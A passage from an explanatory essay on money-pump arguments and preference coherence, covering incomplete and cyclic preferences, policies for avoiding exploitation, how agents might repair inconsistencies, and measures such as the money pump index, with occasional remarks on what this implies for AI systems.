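So an agent can keep cyclic preferences without losing money, but only by sometimes turning down an option it prefers. If the diner refuses a free mushroom slice when the waiter wasn't planning a money pump, she gives up a slice she prefers even though there was no exploitation to avoid.

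### A pump for preferential gaps

An agent with incomplete preferences is better placed to avoid exploitation than one with cyclic preferences. Suppose someone owns the Fabergé egg (A) and has a preferential gap between it and the wedding album (B), meaning that they prefer neither and that a dollar or two either way doesn't change this. They prefer A to the egg less $1 (A-minus), but have no preference between B and either A or A-minus.

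A dealer offers the egg's owner the album in exchange for the egg, and then offers the egg back for the album plus $1. The owner might accept the first trade, since they don't prefer the egg to the album. They might then accept the second, since they don't prefer the album to the egg less $1. They would end up with the egg and $1 less, having moved from A to A-minus. If they decide on each offer by tossing a fair coin, this happens one time in four.

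The owner doesn't have to lose, however, because they can refuse either swap without going against any preference. Gustafsson notes that the scheme is also poor for the dealer, because an owner who accepts the album may keep it, leaving the dealer with an egg in exchange for the album.

EJT proposes a policy that removes the risk: the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An owner who has traded the egg for the album will then refuse to trade the album for the egg minus $1, so anyone following the policy ends up with either the egg or the album.

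The policy also works against longer series of offers. An agent is exploited only if it ends up with something it likes less than an option it passed up earlier, and the policy forbids that.

EJT also proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences by refusing an option Y and taking an option Z when it prefers Y to Z. The policy rules out Y only if the agent has already turned down some X that it prefers to Y. If the agent also prefers Y to Z, then by transitivity it prefers X to Z, so the policy rules out Z as well.

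The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades it will face, and that it can use backward induction. Foresight ensures that the policy always permits at least one option. Without it, an owner could trade the egg for the album, lose the album, and then be offered only options worse than the egg. EJT argues that a loss due to ignorance or poor reasoning would not show any fault in the agent's preferences. That is fair, but a real AI system will often not know what offers are coming. One of EJT's readers added that remembering past options takes resources, and that some exchanges can't be refused, as when a wolf attacks a sheep.

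Applying the same policy to the diner shows why transitivity is needed. Suppose she refuses to pay the waiter and then refuses the pineapple. When he offers mushroom, the policy forbids her to take it, because she has already turned down pineapple, which she prefers to mushroom. She keeps her onion and her dollar, but she has had to refuse a slice she prefers to the one she holds, which the egg's owner never has to do.

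### Wentworth's policy and Petersen's rule

*Why Subagents?*, an earlier forum post by the AI-safety researcher John Wentworth, suggested a simpler policy for agents with gaps in their preferences. As EJT describes it, the agent trades only when it strictly prefers what it would get to what it has. The owner of the egg would never accept the album, so would never have to pay to get the egg back.

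This fails when an intermediate swap leads to something better. Suppose the dealer offers the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. Under Wentworth's policy, the owner refuses the album and keeps the egg. They pay no one, but they have followed a dominated strategy, because the two swaps would have left them with the egg and a dollar.

EJT's policy is not enough here without foresight. As worded, it rules out options that are worse than something the agent has already turned down, and an owner who keeps the egg has not turned anything down beforehand. But an owner who looks ahead sees that accepting the album leads either to the album, which is not worse than the egg, or to the egg plus a dollar, which is better.

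Comparing whole plans is simpler. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the philosopher Sami Petersen set out a formal rule for this. Roughly, the agent follows a plan that is acceptable to it now and was not worse than any plan available earlier. In the case of the egg and the extra dollar, the rule excludes keeping the egg, because the owner prefers the plan of making both swaps.

When no chance is involved, such a plan stays acceptable because moving through the decision tree can rule out outcomes but can't add new ones. If the agent preferred nothing in the full set to its chosen outcome, it will prefer nothing in the smaller set to that outcome either. Such an outcome always exists if the set is finite and the agent's strict preferences are transitive.

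Chance matters because a coin toss can change what a plan offers. In Gustafsson's money pump for independence, for example, once the coin lands heads, the person prefers a certain $1 million and can stick to their plan only by refusing it. An agent that violates independence therefore needs resolve, as the diner does, but an agent whose only irregularity is a preferential gap does not.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Petersen, EJT and Bales to argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. They propose that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but do not fit any single utility function.

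### Gustafsson's reply

Gustafsson has a longer pump that is meant to force the owner into the losing trades. It depends on a principle of caution, which he derives from the simple pump for the egg. He argues that swapping the egg for the album and then paying to get the egg back is irrational as a whole, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. Paying for the egg is not, because by then the owner can no longer have it for free and does not prefer the album to the egg less $1. The irrational choice must therefore be giving up the egg, which is also the choice the owner would regret in hindsight.

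So a rational owner stops if continuing could lead to something worse than what they can have now but nothing better. Gustafsson then arranges four offers so that this caution costs the owner money. As before, accepting any offer ends the trading.

| Offer | If the owner accepts | If the owner refuses | What the cautious owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, less $1 | Goes to offer 2 | Accepts, because going on could lead to the egg less $2 and to nothing they prefer to the egg less $1 |
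| 2 | Egg, less $2 | Goes to offer 3 | Might do either, having no preference between this and the album |
| 3 | Album | Goes to offer 4 | Accepts, because going on could lead to the album less $1 and to nothing they prefer to the album |
| 4 | Album, less $1 | Keeps the egg | Might do either |

The owner pays a dollar at once, though refusing all four offers would have left them with the egg for free.

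EJT's policy also defeats this pump. By the fourth offer, the owner has turned down the free album, so they will not take the album less $1. They also will not take the egg less $2, because they have turned down the egg less $1. If they refuse to pay at the start, they can only end up with the egg or the free album, so they have no reason to pay as a precaution.

Gustafsson discusses a similar escape, which he calls the Conservative Approach, on which an agent follows its plan as long as it does not prefer to depart from it. He agrees that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he sees no reason why it would be required. Suppose the owner planned to keep the egg and has reached the fourth offer. Their only reason for not planning to take the album less $1 was that they could have had the album for free, and now they can't. Gustafsson made the same point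 against EJT in their forum exchange, arguing that an owner who has already swapped the egg for the album then has no reason to rule out the egg less $1.

If he is right, the owner can rationally either pay for the egg or keep the album. An agent that always settles such cases as EJT suggests does nothing irrational at any step, and it never loses. This weakens the prediction that advanced AI systems will ignore options they can no longer reach. A system that ignored them would lose money it could have kept without going against its preferences. It is hard to see why a capable designer would build such a system, or why one able to change its own habits would stay that way.

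### "Why Not Subagents?"

In 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with preferential gaps have a reason to get rid of them. They model such an agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences, and the agent makes a trade only if no member objects. Such a committee misses opportunities, and its members would benefit from signing a contract.

Suppose one member cares only about money and the other only about free time. Tomorrow the agent will get one of two equally likely offers: it gains 3 units of money and loses 1 unit of time, or it gains 3 units of time and loses 1 unit of money. If each member vetoes whatever harms them, the agent will refuse either offer. But if they agree tonight to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit, so both would sign. The agent would then accept either offer, as it would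 if it had a settled rate of exchange between money and time.

More generally, suppose the committee can foresee every offer and use random devices in its contracts. Then any contract that can't be changed to help one member without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. That sum is a single utility function, so an agent that maximises it behaves as if its preferences were complete. The geometry is much the same as in Wald's theorem.

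This argument succeeds against an agent that follows Wentworth's original policy. It is weaker against an agent that compares whole plans, because that agent already prefers accepting both offers to refusing both, so it gets the gain without a contract. If someone offers it only one of the trades and it expects no others, it can still have a preferential gap between accepting and refusing, and the gap may remain even if the offer improves slightly.

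Some of the supposed gains are also not gains to the agent. Suppose someone is choosing between careers and counts each unit of money as worth somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 units of love, with no fact about where in that range. They prefer one option to another only if it comes out ahead at every rate in the range. Accountancy offers only 10 units of money, worth between 4 and 6 units of love, and music offers only 5 units of love, so they have no preference between the two. A better-paid accountancy job, with 11 units of money, is worth between 4.4 and 6.6 units of love, so they still have no preference between accountancy and music.

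Now suppose the person is an accountant who could move to music, with a 10% chance of later getting the better-paid accountancy job. At a rate of 0.4, moving is worth 4.94 and staying is worth 4, but at a rate of 0.6, moving is worth 5.16 and staying is worth 6. The person therefore does not prefer the move, although it may look like a free improvement because it shifts some probability from a worse accountancy job to a better one. By their own standards, they lose nothing by staying.

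Wentworth and Lorell's argument is strongest where an agent plans many choices together. An agent that foresees more of its future offers will more often find bundles of trades that every part of it prefers, and its behaviour across those trades will better fit a single set of weights. A reader of EJT's post reached a similar conclusion by considering an agent's memory of past choices instead of contracts. If an agent with incomplete preferences has to act consistently with the options it turned down, its preferences may look complete to an outside observer once it has met most of the options it will ever face.

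EJT welcomed the comment and said he was still working out his view. A separate reply objected that the comment reads too much into the choices. If the owner always accepts the album and then refuses to pay for the egg, we learn only that they do not prefer the egg, with or without the dollar, to the album. We do not learn what they would choose if offered just the egg and the album. An agent that has settled all its choices in one plan may never face that choice, and its preference gaps would then make no difference to what it does. The gaps would still show in the behavior of an agent that keeps getting offers it did not plan for.

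## Why would an incoherent agent become more coherent, and what part do resources play?

Omohundro assumed that an agent that can see its own losses will want to stop them. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) argues that this pressure to avoid losses also pushes agents towards pursuing goals. But Grace has also found it puzzling where the pressure comes from.

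To an onlooker, a customer who pays $3 for a series of pizza swaps and ends up with the original pizza has lost $3. Grace thinks the loss is less obvious from the customer's point of view. The money could have bought more pizza, but it bought swaps that the customer considered improvements. It is therefore unclear why the customer should change their preferences because of the lost money and ignore the improvements.

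In the three-swap pump, the agent prefers each holding to the one before, but it also prefers the first, A with $10, to the last, A with $7. Including money turns the cycle of three goods into a cycle of four holdings. Yasgur (2007), in *money pump argument*, points out that the agent ends where it started as far as its preferences over the three goods are concerned, and is worse off only because it prefers more money to less. It could break the cycle by giving up that preference and keeping the rest, but the money pump argument assumes that it won't.

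### An apple with two prices

Grace's main example is an agent that values an apple at $1 and also at $2. She draws its preferences on a graph of apples against dollars, using indifference curves, which are lines joining holdings that an agent likes equally. If an apple is always worth $1 to an agent, four apples lie on the same line as three apples and $1, or two apples and $2. That agent will accept trades along its line or up to a better one, but never to a worse one.

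At $2 an apple, the lines have a different slope. An agent that uses both rates has two sets of lines, and it can switch between them wherever they cross. Two apples are worth $4 at the $2 rate, and $4 is worth four apples at the $1 rate, so the agent is implicitly indifferent between two apples and four. A trader can also run these exchanges in reverse, buying the agent's apples at $1 each and selling them back at $2, which halves the agent's stock each time.

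The inconsistency spreads to everything else with a price. If the agent sells an apple for $2 and buys one for $1, it has as many apples as before and an extra dollar. It was indifferent to both trades, so it is implicitly indifferent to gaining a dollar. A $2 loaf of bread is also worth one apple at the first rate and two at the second. Grace concludes that a single bad rate could leave the agent effectively indifferent between all outcomes, much as every statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic. She says the damage might stay within a limited region, but that she has not worked this out.

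An agent that was indifferent between all outcomes would have no reason to reform, since it could just as well count becoming less coherent as an improvement. But Grace thinks slightly incoherent people don't regard themselves as indifferent to everything, and they seem to her to grow more coherent over time. She asks why, and whether the explanation would also apply to an AI with an alien mind.

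### From "implicitly indifferent" to "indifferent"

The agent is implicitly indifferent between two apples and four because a chain of acceptable trades connects them. We can infer that it would be indifferent when offered both only if we assume that its indifference is transitive, and that assumption may fail for an agent with inconsistent prices. Such an agent may be indifferent between two apples and $4, and between $4 and four apples, but still choose four apples over two.

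The comparison with logic supports this reading. Someone who has written down two different dates for the same meeting has contradictory beliefs. In classical logic, any claim follows from a contradiction, but this person doesn't therefore believe every claim. Similarly, an agent need not have every preference that follows from its prices.

Having two prices for the same thing is not always inconsistent. Someone who will pay at most $1 for an apple and will not sell one for less than $2 trades very little. Grace's agent can be exploited because it will buy or sell at either price.

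Even if the agent prefers four apples to two, the standard money pump does not apply to it directly. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the standard pump covers only preference cycles. Grace's agent has one strict preference and two indifferences. Mongin discusses an extension that Gustafsson published in 2010, which replaces the three options with three lotteries. In the apple case, each lottery is a ticket whose prize depends on whether a spinner stops on red, green or blue.

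| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | four apples | two apples | $4 |
| Ticket 2 | two apples | $4 | four apples |
| Ticket 3 | $4 | four apples | two apples |

The agent prefers ticket 1's prize to ticket 2's on red and is indifferent between their prizes on green and on blue. A ticket that is better on one colour and no worse on the others is better overall, so the agent prefers ticket 1 to ticket 2. In the same way, it prefers ticket 2 to ticket 3 because of blue, and ticket 3 to ticket 1 because of green. These preferences form a cycle, so a dealer can charge the agent for each swap.

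So Grace's agent can have a definite preference for more apples and still lose apples or money. That weakens the claim that it has no basis for objecting to the loss. But the agent followed its own preferences in every trade, so it still needs a reason to trust its comparison of the start and finish over the comparisons behind each trade.

### The fifteen plates

The AI-safety researcher Steve Byrnes answered Grace by describing how people come to have cyclic preferences. Nobody can hold a whole future in mind, so people form preferences about the parts they attend to, and these preferences may conflict.

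Byrnes's example is a choice of prizes, loosely based on a chapter of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Prize A is five lovely plates, prize B is five lovely plates and ten ugly ones, and prize C is five ordinary plates. Someone who sees only A and B may choose B, because it has more plates. Given B and C, the same person may choose C, because its plates are better on average. Given C and A, they choose A for the same reason. Byrnes knows of no experiment that has tested this exact set of choices.

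One reader objected that nobody should choose C over B, since B contains five plates that are better than anything in C. Byrnes replied that the fifteen plates in B might all be of one design and mixed together, with two-thirds cracked or chipped. Many people would then reject the whole set without thinking to pick out the good ones. Yaakov T, in *All of Yaakov T's Comments + Replies*, asked why those people wouldn't also choose A over B. Byrnes thought that seeing the five good plates on their own in A might prompt people to think of splitting up B. His cycle therefore depends on people noticing different things when they compare each pair of prizes.

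Suppose a dealer charges this person 25 cents for each swap, from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. After the three swaps, they have the same plates and 75 cents less. Byrnes expects them to notice, because they will also compare what they have with what they had three steps earlier.

This is a good reason to give the last comparison more weight. In choosing between prizes, the person had to weigh the number of plates against their quality, and changed their mind about which mattered more. When they compare the finish with the start, nothing makes up for the 75 cents they lost.

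Byrnes adds that people and other agents will usually want more money, all else equal, because money helps with so many other aims. Agents with very different goals tend to want the same means, which writers on AI call instrumental convergence. This explains why the preference for money is likely to survive. To keep all three preferences about plates, the person would have to stop caring about 75 cents, which would affect everything else they buy, while changing one preference about plates would affect hardly anything else.

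Byrnes also argues that people have a reason to look for such conflicts, because removing each one lets them satisfy all their other preferences better. He compares them to traders who look for price differences between markets and, by profiting from them, make prices more consistent. A person who repeatedly notices that two of their habits work against each other, and benefits from fixing this, will learn to look for more cases. They would not gain in a comparable way from creating new conflicts, so the process tends toward fewer conflicts, which is the kind of direction Grace was asking for.

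However, the person can end the waste without making their preferences consistent. They can refuse the third swap and never decide whether they care more about the number of plates or their quality. If they do decide, they will have to sacrifice either number or quality in some later choice. Consistency also takes effort, and Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. Byrnes's argument gives an agent a reason to repair only the inconsistencies that waste its resources, and only when the repair uses less than it saves.

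### Things that are not for sale

Another of Grace's readers suggested that an inconsistency might stay contained if the agent refuses to trade some goods for others. People do this with what psychologists and philosophers call sacred values. The book chapter *Resisting Comparisons of Comparable Items* (2022) describes these as values that people will not trade for ordinary ones, or even consider trading, and argues that it can be reasonable to hold them.

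Imagine a family with cyclic preferences over three heirlooms: a watch, a ring and a bundle of letters. If the family never gives or takes money for any of them, a dealer can take it through the cycle any number of times without making any money. The prices it will pay for groceries can stay consistent. Grace's argument that one bad rate spreads everywhere fails here, because the rate spreads only through trades.

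The reader's suggestion that one-way trade might be enough is partly right. Suppose the family will spend money on heirlooms but will never sell one. If its prices for groceries are inconsistent, a dealer can take its money but not the watch. But if its preferences over the heirlooms are cyclic, the dealer can charge for every swap, and the family loses money because its sacred values are inconsistent.

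Philosophy Talk's *A Puzzle About Sacred Values Part II* proposes that ordinary preferences and sacred values belong to separate psychological systems. The post casts doubt on the idea that people have truly intransitive preferences, partly because it is hard to see why natural selection would have favoured them. On this view, what looks like one inconsistent ranking may come from two systems that have never had to be consistent with each other.

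But an agent that refuses to trade one value for another sometimes has to choose between them anyway. A hospital that will not put a price on a life still has to spend its budget on some patients and not others.

### One hospital, two prices for a life

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* builds on the case of Robert, a hospital administrator, from an experiment published in 2000. Participants read that Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and higher salaries for doctors. Most were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky points out that better equipment presumably saves lives too.

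He gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a list of ways to spend it. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives, or about $33,000 per life. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100 lives, or $100 per life. Johnny's transplant costs $1 million and saves one life.

Suppose one ward can save another life for every $10,000 it gets, while a second ward needs $50,000 for each life. If Robert moves $50,000 from the second ward to the first, one more patient dies in the second ward and five more survive in the first, so the same money saves four more lives.

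We can turn this into a general rule. Let L₁(*x*) be the number of lives that the first ward saves with *x* dollars, and L₂(*y*) the number that the second saves with *y* dollars, where *x* + *y* is fixed. If Robert moves a small sum *d* from the second ward to the first, the number of lives saved changes by about

*d* × (L₁′(*x*) − L₂′(*y*))

where L₁′ and L₂′ are the marginal returns, meaning the extra lives saved per extra dollar. In the example, the difference is 1/10,000 − 1/50,000 = 0.00008 lives per dollar, which comes to 4 lives for $50,000. As long as the marginal returns differ, Robert can save more lives by moving money to the ward where the return is higher. So if both wards get some money, he saves the most lives when L₁′(*x*) = L₂′(*y*).

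As he does this, the cost of saving a life in one ward will usually move closer to the cost in the other, because the first ward runs out of cheap ways to save lives and the second gives up its most expensive ones. If both costs reach $25,000, his choices are consistent with putting that price on a life.

Yudkowsky notes that large, indivisible projects complicate the rule. A project that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 per life, but Robert can't afford it. If he has $4 million left, he may have to choose a project that saves 8 lives for $4 million over one that saves 15 lives for $5 million. The rule works best when each option is small compared with the budget.

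Robert's two prices are inconsistent in the same way as Grace's two prices for an apple. He values one life at $50,000 at one ward and five lives at $50,000 in total at the other, so by her argument he would be implicitly indifferent between saving one person and saving five. He is not indifferent, because he cares only about the number of lives saved. He has reason to fix his prices because he wants to save more people, even if he doesn't value money for its own sake.

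The argument also works if Robert has more than one aim. If he trades children's lives against elderly patients' lives at inconsistent rates, he can end up like Alice with her fruit, saving fewer people in one group than he could have and no more in the other.

However, Robert's aims are already consistent. He wants to save more lives, or more in each age group, and only his spending is inconsistent. The aims of an agent with cyclic preferences are themselves inconsistent.

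### Money as a measuring stick

Wentworth argues that the money pump and similar arguments all depend on something that works like money, which he calls a measuring stick of utility. Amounts of it must add up across decisions, so that paying $1 twice means paying $2, and more of it must be better when everything else is equal. Lengths on a ruler work similarly, since they add up along a straight line and a larger number means a longer line.

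With such a resource, an observer can work out the agent's other preferences from what it spends. If the agent spends some of the resource to get from Y to X, it prefers X to Y. If it could have reached the same outcome for less, however events turned out, it has wasted resources. Someone who pays $3 to go from anchovy pizza through two other toppings and back to anchovy either has no consistent ranking of the toppings or doesn't want more money when the topping is the same.

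A reader asked why Wentworth needs a resource, since the circle is visible in the preferences themselves. Another replied that a circle doesn't seem to be a problem if it uses up no resources. The second reader has the better argument on Grace's question, because the pattern of preferences shows that an agent is inconsistent but doesn't give it a reason to change.

Wentworth's readers also refined his account of a resource. One pointed out that dollars need not all be equally valuable. An extra dollar may matter much less to a rich person than to a poor one, but the money pump still works as long as it matters somewhat. Another noted that resources help an agent only if it controls them, and may harm it if they belong to an enemy. A third asked whether understanding counts as a resource, imagining someone with no money or contacts who understands the world so well that any project they begin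 is likely to succeed.

Such cases make it hard to say in general what a resource is. Wentworth asks how a program could find the resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics, where nobody has labelled anything as money or energy. He calls this the measuring stick problem. He relies on resources because he thinks a system that wastes them will usually be less able to steer the world towards particular outcomes, but he describes this argument as intuitive rather than mathematical.

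### When the aims themselves run in a circle

People want money for what it can buy. If what they want to buy forms a cycle, it isn't clear that more money is better for them. Take the agent from the three-swap pump, and suppose it uses money only to pay for swaps. If it spends all it has, $1 takes it to C, which it prefers to A. With $2 it ends up with B, which it likes less than A, and with $3 it is back at A. So compared with having no money, having some can leave this agent better off, worse off, or no different.

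If the agent could never use its money for anything except going around the preference cycle again, it is hard to say what it would lose by doing that now instead of keeping the money. Grace's puzzle applies fully in this case, and calling money a resource does not answer it.

Almost any other use for money changes this. The pizza customer who pays $3 to end up with the slice they started with also has rent to pay, and having $3 less for rent is a loss whichever topping they like best. The other use can even be more pizza. If the customer prefers two slices of any kind to one slice of the same kind, the $3 could have bought more of whatever they ended up with. So money keeps its value as long as the agent's preferences are consistent over some of the things money can buy, and the objection holds only for an agent whose cycle covers all of them.

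The agent must also care about where it ends up. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes imagines a restaurant customer who has no preference about pizza but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. This customer pays for the same swaps as someone caught in a money pump, but has no reason to stop because the swaps are cheap entertainment. Someone who thinks it right to accept any swap a waiter proposes has no reason to stop either.

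The agent must also be able to move the resource from one use to another. If a donor gave the money on condition that the second ward spend it, Robert can't move $50,000 to the first. Saving a life will still cost five times as much in one ward as in the other, but he isn't wasting money that he could have spent better.

Even when these conditions hold, an agent that considers each trade on its own never makes the comparison that would reveal its loss. The person with the plates noticed because they remembered their first prize and looked back over the whole series of trades. An AI system would need to do the same, or predict the whole series in advance, before the loss could give it a reason to change.

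The agent can't tell which preference to change by looking back. As Yudkowsky says of the pizzas, any of the six possible rankings would end the cycle, and there is no logical reason to prefer one of them. An agent with many inconsistencies will probably have to fix them a few at a time, and it may still lose money meanwhile.

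## If an agent repairs one inconsistency, can it still be exploited?

An agent that repairs one inconsistency can still be exploited unless the repair removes every cycle. With three options and no ties, reversing any one preference in a cycle produces a consistent ranking. With four options, cycles can share preferences, and a change that breaks one cycle may leave another intact or create a new one.

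Suppose an agent has these six preferences:

- A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A
- C over A
- B over D

The agent holds A, treats each offer as the only one it will get, and pays $1 for any swap to an option it prefers. A dealer swaps the agent's A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The agent now has A again and $3 less. It notices this, as the owner of the plates did, and decides to reverse one of the three preferences that led it to make these trades.

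If the agent reverses its preference for A over B, its preferences form the ranking B, C, D, A, with no cycle. It will still pay to trade up from A, but each trade gets it something it prefers, and it stops when it reaches B.

If the agent reverses "C over A" instead, it breaks the cycle the dealer used. But A, B and D still form a cycle, and A, C and D now form a new one. The table shows two more laps.

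| Lap | Swaps | Total paid | Preference the agent then reverses | Cycles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to C to B to A | $3 | C over A | A-B-D, A-C-D, A-B-C-D |
| 2 | A to D to B to A | $6 | B over D | A-C-D, B-C-D, A-B-C-D |
| 3 | A to D to C to A | $9 | D over A | B-C-D |

Every repair broke the cycle that had just cost the agent money. Yet the agent had three cycles at the start and still had three after its second repair, because neither of those repairs broke the long cycle A-B-C-D. While the long cycle remains, either preference between A and C creates a shorter one. If the agent prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if it prefers A to C, then A, C and D do. Either preference between B and D likewise creates another cycle.

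The third repair removes the long cycle. The agent now prefers A to everything else, so while it holds A, no dealer can tempt it with a swap. But if A breaks and the agent gets D as a replacement, the dealer can trade it repeatedly through B, C and D, charging $3 per cycle.

### A limit on the number of repairs

Suppose that each repair permanently settles the agent's preference over at least one new pair of options, and that the settled preferences never form a cycle. Then the agent makes at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 repairs, the number of pairs among *n* options. With four options, that is six repairs. If the agent pays for at most one lap before each repair, and a lap costs at most $4, it loses at most $24.

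A repair of this kind is always available. If the settled preferences contain no cycle, they all agree with at least one ranking of all the options. The preferences in a cycle can't all agree with that ranking, so at least one goes against it. That preference can't be settled yet, so the agent can reverse it without creating a cycle among its settled preferences.

This suggests a simple policy in which the agent picks a ranking in advance and, whenever a cycle costs it money, reverses a preference in the cycle that disagrees with the ranking. It needs one repair if it picks B, C, D, A, and two if it picks A, B, C, D (for "C over A" and "D over A"). Either way it does better than the agent in the table, which chose each repair without regard to the others. But the agent has to choose its ranking before it has learned much about which preferences it cares about most.

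The limit fails if the agent undoes its repairs. Suppose it again reverses "C over A" after the first lap. The dealer then takes it from A to D to C and back to A. This time the agent blames its new preference for A over C and reverses that. It now has its original preferences and $6 less, and the dealer can repeat this until the money runs out. An agent that remembered why it had changed its mind would probably see the problem, but one that judges each loss by itself would not, even though each repair addresses a real inconsistency.

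The limit also fails if new options keep arriving. Suppose the agent has reached the ranking B, C, D, A, then finds a fifth option, E, which it prefers to B but likes less than A. Its preferences now form a cycle through all five. Adding an option to *n* existing ones creates *n* new pairs, so going from 10 options to 11 raises the limit from 45 repairs to 55. The limit is finite at any moment, but the total number of repairs is unlimited if options never stop arriving.

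Even a fixed set of 20 goods gives an agent over a million combinations it could own, and about 550 billion pairs of combinations to compare. No agent could settle its preferences over all of those pairs by taking a loss on each one.

The agent could avoid most of the losses by placing each new option in its ranking when the option first appears. It compares the new option with the one in the middle of the ranking, then with the middle of whichever half the new option belongs in, and so on. Ten comparisons are enough to place a new option among 1,000, and the agent infers its preferences between the new option and the other 990 from that position. No cycle can arise, but the agent may end up with some preferences it would not have formed by comparing the two options directly.

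### Finding the fewest reversals

The agent in the table made three changes and still had a cycle, though one change would have been enough. To find the smallest number of changes, it could list every ranking and count how many of its preferences disagree with each. Four options have 24 rankings, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem. They draw each preference as an arrow from one option to another and look for the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. Some methods are faster than listing every ranking, but the problem is NP-hard. A method that always solved it in a time that grew only as a fixed power of the number of options would give similarly fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them. Richard Karp proved the problem NP-hard in 1972 for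 arrows in general. In the 2000s, Noga Alon, and separately Pierre Charbit, Stéphan Thomassé and Anders Yeo, proved it for the case here, in which every pair of options has an arrow between them.

However, an agent can stop losing money without making the smallest possible repair. It can take any ranking and count the preferences that disagree with it. If more than half disagree, it can turn the ranking upside down, and then fewer than half will. So it can always become consistent by reversing at most half its preferences, which means at most three for four options. For 1,000 options, this could mean as many as 249,750 reversals, many of them unnecessary. The agent can also get close to the minimum number of reversals, since Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that an efficient method can come within any chosen percentage of it.

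The economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester use the same search to measure how inconsistent a person is in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*. Their swaps index is the number of swaps separating the person's choices from the closest ranking. When all the choices are between pairs, this is the smallest number of choices that must be reversed to fit a ranking. The agent that paid $9 made no progress on this measure, because it was one reversal away from a ranking before its first repair and after every repair.

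Counting cycles is less useful. The agent began with three, but all three include "A over B", so they amount to a single problem. *The Implications of Experimental Design for Choice Data* (2022) shows how the structure of the choices people face can make some cycles depend on others. There may be several largest possible collections of independent cycles, but they all have the same size, so that size can serve as a count of inconsistencies.

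### How much could a dealer take?

These counts treat a cycle that costs a penny the same as one that costs a fortune. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), the economists Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed measuring inconsistency in money, using ordinary shopping records. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another cost the same, they infer that she likes the first at least as much. If the other was cheaper, they infer that she prefers the first. A cycle of such choices with at least one strict preference violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

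*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives a small example with three shopping trips. The table lists the cost of each basket at each trip's prices, taking the prices as dollars.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices on trip 1 | $11 (bought) | $8 | $15 |
| Prices on trip 2 | $7 | $9 (bought) | $8 |
| Prices on trip 3 | $12 | $13 | $15 (bought) |

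On trip 1, the shopper paid $11 for basket 1 when she could have bought basket 2 for $8. On trip 2, she paid $9 for basket 2 when she could have bought basket 1 for $7. A dealer who knew this could buy basket 2 at the first trip's prices and basket 1 at the second's, for $15 in all. He could then sell her basket 1 for $11 and basket 2 for $9, for a profit of $5. The money pump index of the cycle is this profit divided by what she spent, $5/$20, or 25%.

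For a cycle of any length, the index is

MPI = Σ (cost of the basket bought − cost of the next basket in the cycle) ÷ Σ (cost of the basket bought)

where each trip's costs are at that trip's prices. Baskets 2 and 3 form another cycle, with an index of (1 + 2)/24 = 12.5%. All three baskets form a third, with an index of (3 + 1 + 3)/35 = 20%. Baskets 1 and 3 do not form one by themselves, because basket 3 was too expensive on the first trip. The shopper's average is about 19.2%.

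Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households in an American city between 1991 and 1993. They found violations in 396 households, or four in five, but most were small. The index was typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of an average monthly bill of $213. They could not rule out that the households were consistent and that errors in the recorded prices caused the apparent violations, though they admit that their test tends to miss real ones. Poorer, older, smaller and less educated households had more severe violations.

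The dealer in this study is hypothetical, so a household with an index of 6% did not lose any money. In some experiments, people do lose real money this way. The result shows that exploitability is a matter of degree, and that an agent can violate the axiom repeatedly while leaving a dealer little to gain.

The average is hard to compute exactly because the number of possible cycles grows so fast. The household data cover 26 periods, which allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ cycles, and finding the exact average is another NP-hard problem. The original study considered only cycles of two, three or four purchases. Kader puts a household's *n* purchases in a random order and uses that order to select (*n* − 1)² cycles, or 625 for 26 purchases. Adding and subtracting these cycles produces every other cycle. Long cycles appear in such sets less often than short ones, so Kader gives the long ones more weight.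 For most households, the estimate settled after 1,200 random orders.

Across the 396 households, Kader's average was 6.07%, compared with 6.10% using only short cycles. So the shortcut made little difference, at least for food shoppers. Kader notes that random orders would rarely find a person's violations if they occurred only in very long cycles.

Repairing a mild cycle can raise the average, because the average covers only the cycles that remain. If the shopper in the example removed the 12.5% cycle and kept the other two, her average would rise from 19.2% to 22.5%, even though she would have become more consistent. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) uses a total instead of an average. Its arbitrageur also exploits violations of a stricter condition, so it can profit from some shoppers who satisfy the usual axiom. If utility is the value of the goods plus the money left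 over, the amount the arbitrageur can extract in the long run is related to the utility the shopper wastes.

### Nearly coherent beliefs

Partial repairs work more smoothly for beliefs. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel measure how far someone's degrees of belief, or credences, are from the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. One way to do this is to add up the changes needed to reach that set. The person in Yudkowsky's coin example, who has a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails, is 0.3 away, because the two must sum to 1.

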